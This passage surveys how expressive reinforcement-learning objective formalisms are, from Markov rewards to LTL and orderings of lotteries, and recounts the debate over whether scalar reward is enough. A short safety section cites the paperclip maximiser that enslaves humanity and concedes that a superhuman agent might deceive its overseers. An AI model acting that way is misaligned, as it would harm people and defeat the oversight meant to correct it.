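A designer whose goal doesn't fit a Markov reward can state it in other ways, such as a reward machine, a formula in temporal logic or a rule that combines several returns. Subramani and colleagues compared 17 ways of stating objectives, which they call objective-specification formalisms. For every pair, they proved whether the first can express everything the second can.

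### A map of 17 formalisms

In this comparison, an objective ranks all stationary policies in an environment, with ties allowed. Formalism X can express formalism Y if X can produce every ranking that Y can, in every environment with finitely many states and actions. One such environment where Y can produce a ranking that X can't is therefore enough to show that X can't express Y.

Because an objective must rank all policies, none of the 17 formalisms can leave two policies incomparable. The definition also lets the designer write a new objective for each environment. Ordinary rewards fail at modal tasks, such as always being able to return to the start, only when the same reward has to work in many environments, so the comparison doesn't capture that failure.

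Markov rewards, long-run average rewards and linear temporal logic (LTL) are near the bottom of the resulting diagram, and none of the three can express everything that either of the others can. Reward machines can express everything Markov rewards can, and more. Functions that assign a number to each whole trajectory, with policies scored by the average, can express everything these four can.

Two other extensions of Markov rewards fall outside this group. Regularised reinforcement learning adds a term that depends on how a policy spreads its probability over actions, for example to discourage randomness. Outer nonlinear rewards apply a function to the policy's expected return, whereas a risk-averse utility such as √G is applied to each return before averaging.

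A function of the whole lottery over trajectories can express everything that the methods discussed so far can. Arbitrary numerical scores for policies and arbitrary orderings of lotteries are both more expressive, but neither can express everything the other can. A direct ranking of all policies is the most expressive, since it can express any objective by definition, but the designer has to work out the whole ranking.

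### Three separating examples

Suppose a robot chooses once between routes A and B, and the designer's only preference is that it take A with probability at least 0.5. An outer nonlinear reward, which applies a nonlinear function to the expected return, can express this. If A earns 1 and B earns 0, the expected return is the probability of taking A, and the function gives 1 when that probability is at least 0.5 and 0 otherwise.

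No score for trajectories can do the same. Always taking A must beat always taking B, so u(A) > u(B). But always taking A must tie with tossing a fair coin to choose between them, so u(A) = ½u(A) + ½u(B), which makes the two scores equal.

Another example separates LTL from discounted rewards. A robot starts in a hall, leaves with probability α at each step and can't come back. The formula "always in the hall" gives a score of 1 if α is 0 and a score of 0 otherwise, because a robot with any positive chance of leaving at each step is certain to leave eventually.

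A discounted reward can't produce a jump like this. With a reward of 1 per step in the hall and γ = 0.9, the return is 10 for α = 0, 9.991 for α = 0.0001 and 9.91 for α = 0.001. As α shrinks, the return under any Markov reward or reward machine approaches that of the robot that never leaves. So if all the robots that might leave have the same return, the robot that never leaves must have it too.

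This example depends on the discount factor, which Subramani and colleagues keep constant and below 1. An undiscounted reward of −1 for leaving gives the robot that never leaves an expected total of 0 and all the others −1. An LTL formula is either true or false of a run, so in a world without chance it can't rank three deterministic policies as best, middling and worst, whereas rewards of 1, 0 and −1 per step can.

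The last example is a strict priority. Suppose a robot makes a safe choice with probability a and then a prompt choice with probability b. The designer ranks policies by a and uses b only to break ties. If some score f(a, b) expressed this ranking, the scores from f(a, 0) to f(a, 1) would span an interval for each value of a. Intervals for different values of a could not overlap, because every policy with a higher a must score higher. Each interval would contain a fraction, so each value of a would have its own fraction. But there are more real numbers between 0 and 1 than fractions, so no single number for each policy can express this strict priority, whether or not it comes from a Markov reward.

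### Expressive or easy to optimise

Subramani and colleagues conclude that no formalism is both "dominantly expressive" and straightforward to optimise with current techniques. They prove much of the claim about expressiveness by showing that reward machines, LTL, long-run averages, regularised learning and outer nonlinear rewards can each express a ranking that the other four can't. They suspect, but don't assess, that the most expressive formalisms are hard to optimise. The hardness results for variance limits, hard budgets and LTL support this suspicion.

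| Formalism | What it adds | What it still misses | How hard it is to optimise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Markov reward | The starting point | Opposite choices in two rooms | Easiest, with standard algorithms |
| Reward machine | Finite memory | Counting without a limit | Standard algorithms, but more states |
| LTL | "Always" and "eventually" | Degrees of success | No fixed number of samples is enough for many goals |
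| Long-run average | Endless runs without discounting | Anything that happens only a few times | Usually harder than discounted reward |
| Function of trajectories | Any utility for a whole run | Even splits and minimum probabilities | Easy if a short record is enough, otherwise often impractical |
| Function of several expected returns | Average budgets and max-min rules | Strict priorities | Linear programming for budgets, no general method |
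| Ordering of lotteries | Strict priorities | Behaviour in states the agent never reaches | Special methods for some cases |

Some of the equivalences in the diagram would be little use to an engineer. A function of a single discounted return can express any function of trajectories, because the return can encode the whole run. If the ten possible transitions have rewards 0 to 9 and γ is 0.01, a run whose first three rewards are 3, 7 and 2 has a return that starts 3.0702. A run of 100 steps would need about 200 digits, many more than computers normally store. Similarly, a function of several expected returns can express any function of lotteries only if there is a separate reward for each combination of state, action and next state. With 100 states and four actions, that is 40,000 rewards.

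The diagram also changes if policies can have memory. Orderings of occupancy measures are near the top for stationary policies, but they can't distinguish the robot that tosses a coin once to decide whether to leave immediately or wait forever from the one that waits with probability 10/11 at each step. A reward machine that gives a reward of 1 only for leaving at the first step can distinguish them, because the expected reward is 0.5 for the first robot and about 0.09 for the second.

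Skalse and Abate suggest that when an objective is a smooth function of several expected returns, the learner can follow its slope. This amounts to using a weighted sum of the returns, with weights that change as it learns. If the objective is J₁ × J₂ and the returns are currently 2 and 8, the weights are 8 and 2, so the learner concentrates on the lower return. The method uses ordinary learning steps, but it may stop at a policy that is better than similar ones without being the best overall.

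### Is a scalar reward enough?

Silver, Singh, Precup and Sutton say that a scalar reward can represent weighted combinations of objectives, different trade-offs over time, and attitudes to risk. They are right about weighted combinations, but by the scalarisation theorem a Markov reward cannot correctly rank any other combination of expected returns.

Trade-offs over time are harder when objectives have different discount factors. Suppose a robot can either sweep, worth 3 with a discount factor of 0.5, or deliver a parcel, worth 1 with a discount factor of 0.9, at each step. Sweeping is worth 3, 1.5 and 0.75 at the first three steps, and delivering is worth 1, 0.9 and 0.81, so the robot should sweep twice and then deliver forever. If its state never changes, a Markov reward can at best make the two actions tie, but adding a step counter to the state solves the problem. Skalse and Abate credit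 Pitis, Bailey and Ba with showing in 2022 that such goals can require behaviour that changes over time.

Whether a reward can express a risk attitude also depends on memory. With a running total of past rewards, a reward can express any curved utility of the return. Without that total, the affine-only theorem rules out the usual curved utilities at ordinary fixed discount factors. Even with memory, no reward reproduces the rankings given by variance or CVaR.

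Silver and his co-authors regard methods for multiple objectives and for risk as specialised. They argue that a solution to a specialised problem "does not usually generalise", while a solution to the general problem covers the special cases. *Scalar reward is not enough* uses the same reasoning to reach the opposite conclusion. A scalar is a vector with one entry, so methods for vectors also work for scalars, but methods for scalars do not work for vectors.

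The reply is right as a matter of definition, but generality has drawbacks, one of which the reply mentions. Ordinary one-shot games always have a Nash equilibrium, in which no player gains by changing strategy alone, while games whose players have several objectives may have none. Many methods for budgets and convex goals use an ordinary reward-maximising learner, with an outer rule that keeps changing its reward. Better general learners therefore help with specialised goals too, as Silver and his co-authors would hope, but these methods still need the outer rule.

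*Scalar reward is not enough* also argues from biology. Animals seek food, water, safety and company, and no single brain signal seems to measure success at all of them. Animals need to respond to pain immediately but can put off eating, and food is worth more to them when they are hungry. This is good evidence that animals use many signals, but weak evidence against scalar rewards, because a single reward can depend on hunger if the state includes it. For example, a meal could earn a reward of 5 when the animal is hungry and 1 when it is full.

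A better argument for keeping the scores separate is that the designer may later change their relative weights. Suppose one route has a speed score of 10 and causes 3 units of damage, while another scores 7 and causes 1. With a penalty of 1 point per unit of damage, the routes are worth 7 and 6. If the designer raises the penalty to 2, they are worth 4 and 5. An agent that has learned the two scores separately can switch routes immediately, but one that has learned only the totals 7 and 6 has to learn again. This advantage exists even when a weighted sum expresses the goal perfectly.

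The safety argument starts from an example by Silver and his co-authors, in which an agent receives a reward of 1 for each round pebble it collects. They suggest the agent might learn to use tools, persuade people to help or found a corporation. *Scalar reward is not enough* compares this agent to the paperclip maximiser, an imagined superintelligence that enslaves humanity to make paperclips. In both cases, the danger comes mainly from what the goal leaves out. A vector reward for pebbles and speed would leave out just as much, while a scalar reward that heavily penalised harming people would leave out less.

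Vector rewards make a goal easier to oversee. The reply proposes that an agent learn policies for many trade-offs between objectives and that an overseer choose one. People would then review the results and adjust the trade-off or add an objective. If a parrot gets loose in an automated factory, the agent could notice that it has never had to weigh an animal's safety against production, and shut down or ask for help. If the agent knew only that its total reward was uncertain, people would learn less about what to fix. The reply includes no experiments on this, but Safe RLHF offers some support because annotators agreed more often when they judged help and harm separately. The reply also concedes that a superhuman agent might deceive its overseers.

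### Three replies from defenders of reward

Defenders of the reward hypothesis can respond to a counterexample by enlarging the state. This works when a goal depends on what happens during a run and adding a short record of those events to the state is enough. Examples are the bell, the two rooms, a limit on bumps per delivery and the square root of total earnings.

They can also let the reward depend on the whole history. This works for any goal that gives each run a utility, including goals that need unlimited counting. In the diagram, both replies lead from Markov rewards up to functions of trajectories, but no further. Rewards still cannot express minimum probabilities, even splits or absolute priorities, however much memory the agent has.

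Defenders can deny that these preferences are proper goals. If only finitely many trajectories are possible, any ranking of lotteries that a function of trajectories can't express violates independence or continuity. Subramani and colleagues say one "might justifiably wonder" whether there is much to gain from more expressive formalisms.

The denial is convincing for circular preferences, and for a dislike of variance that leads an agent to throw away reward it could have had. It also works for some goals that seem to require randomness. For example, a manager might want a robot's route to be unpredictable in order to prevent theft. If the environment includes a thief who learns from past runs, an ordinary reward that penalizes each theft can make random routes worthwhile.

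Fairness in lending is similar. A lender that tossed one coin a year to decide which group to approve would give both groups equal chances, but few people would call that fair. Most would want similar approval rates in each year's actual decisions, and a score for the whole year can express that.

Even some modal goals have a substitute of this kind. If the designer wants a robot to be able to return because somebody might call it back, the reward can penalise it for failing to return when called. If calls come occasionally during training, then in any building the robot has a reason to avoid doors that lock behind it. How cautious it is depends on the size of the penalty and how often it is called.

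The claim that these limits don't matter is less convincing when someone else has set the maximum probability, as with the aircraft maker's failure rate. It is partly right about absolute priorities, because people who state them usually accept small risks in practice, but a threshold for acceptable risk violates the independence axiom instead. The claim is weakest for incomparable goods such as pain relief and privacy, because insisting that people must be able to rank them assumes the disputed completeness axiom.

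### The right optimum or the right ranking

Many of these results depend on how much of the intended ranking of policies a reward must reproduce. Skalse and Abate require it to rank every policy correctly, because training rarely finds the best one. Subramani and colleagues call this the most fine-grained test they know of. It therefore detects every difference a coarser test would, but also some that hardly matter. For example, a reward fails if it wrongly ranks two policies that crash on every run, even though nobody would use either.

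If only the best policy matters, then in any single environment where a deterministic stationary policy is best, some Markov reward makes that policy optimal. The table shows which negative results still hold under this weaker requirement when the agent has no extra memory.

| Goal | When only the optimum has to be right |
|---|---|
| Budget on average cost | Fails if the best policy has to randomise |
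| Equal use of two corridors | Fails, because every other split does equally well |
| Ring the bell once, then hand over the parcel | Fails, because the best action at the door changes |
| Cautious utility of total earnings | Fails if the best choice depends on past earnings |
| Absolute priority for safety | Succeeds if a deterministic stationary policy is best |
| Opposite exits in two rooms | Succeeds for either acceptable policy, but not for exactly those two |
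| Always be able to return | Succeeds in each known building, but not with one reward for all |

Skalse and Abate describe a proof by Miura that constrained problems can express strictly more tasks than Markov rewards when each task divides policies into good and bad ones. A constrained problem expresses such a task if exactly the good policies meet its limits, and a Markov reward does so if exactly the good policies are optimal.

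The weaker test is also harder to pass than it looks, because a designer who doesn't already know the right actions needs a reward that picks the right policy in buildings nobody has seen. In one building, the robot's only choice might be between a slow delivery and a quick one with a 1 per cent risk of a crash, and in another the risk might be 2 per cent. Getting every such choice right is close to ranking all lotteries correctly, so most of the axioms apply again.

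Neither test measures how much harm a wrong reward does. Skalse and Abate leave open whether one can bound the loss from replacing an inexpressible goal with a Markov reward that approximates it. That bound would matter more to an engineer than whether a perfect reward exists, because it would help distinguish a reward that misranks a few bad policies, which may be good enough, from one that doubles the average harm, which isn't.

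### Reward as one language among several

Abel and colleagues want researchers to consider risk, constraints, long-run averages and logical formulas as well, without asking them to abandon rewards. They call the reward hypothesis one of three "dogmas" of the field, but add that it hardly deserves the name, because it began as a hypothesis and led to many successful algorithms. Their claim that independence rules out risk-sensitive objectives is slightly too strong, because independence rules out measures such as CVaR but not curved utilities.

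They also describe preferences as "just another language for characterizing goals", and expect there are others. If so, the five axioms show how to translate between preferences and rewards, but not that either can express every goal.

Two rewards in the same language can have the same meaning, in Abel and Ho's sense, even if one is much easier to learn from. Suppose a runner wants to finish a marathon in under four hours and gets a bonus for each improvement in training. If there is no penalty for getting slower, the runner can collect bonuses forever by alternating between slow and fast runs.

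Potential-based shaping prevents this. It gives each state s a potential Φ(s) and adds γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) to the reward for moving from s to s′. Over an endless run, the additions sum to −Φ(s₀), where s₀ is the starting state. Every policy's return therefore changes by the same amount, so the ranking of policies stays the same. The agent still gets useful feedback long before the race.

Subramani and colleagues prove that neither long-run averages nor temporal logic can express every ranking that a Markov reward can. Abel and Ho list both as more expressive than Markov rewards, but "differently expressive" would be more accurate.

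Languages also differ in how easily they combine goals. A rat may want both a blue cheese and a pink one. If each earns a reward of 1, a plan with a 40 per cent chance of getting both and a 60 per cent chance of getting neither is worth 0.8, while a plan that is certain to get exactly one is worth 1. Adding the rewards favours the second plan, but the logical goal "blue and pink" favours the first. Researchers have developed an algebra that combines certain reward-based goals with "and", "or" and "not", so a designer can sometimes use these operators with rewards.
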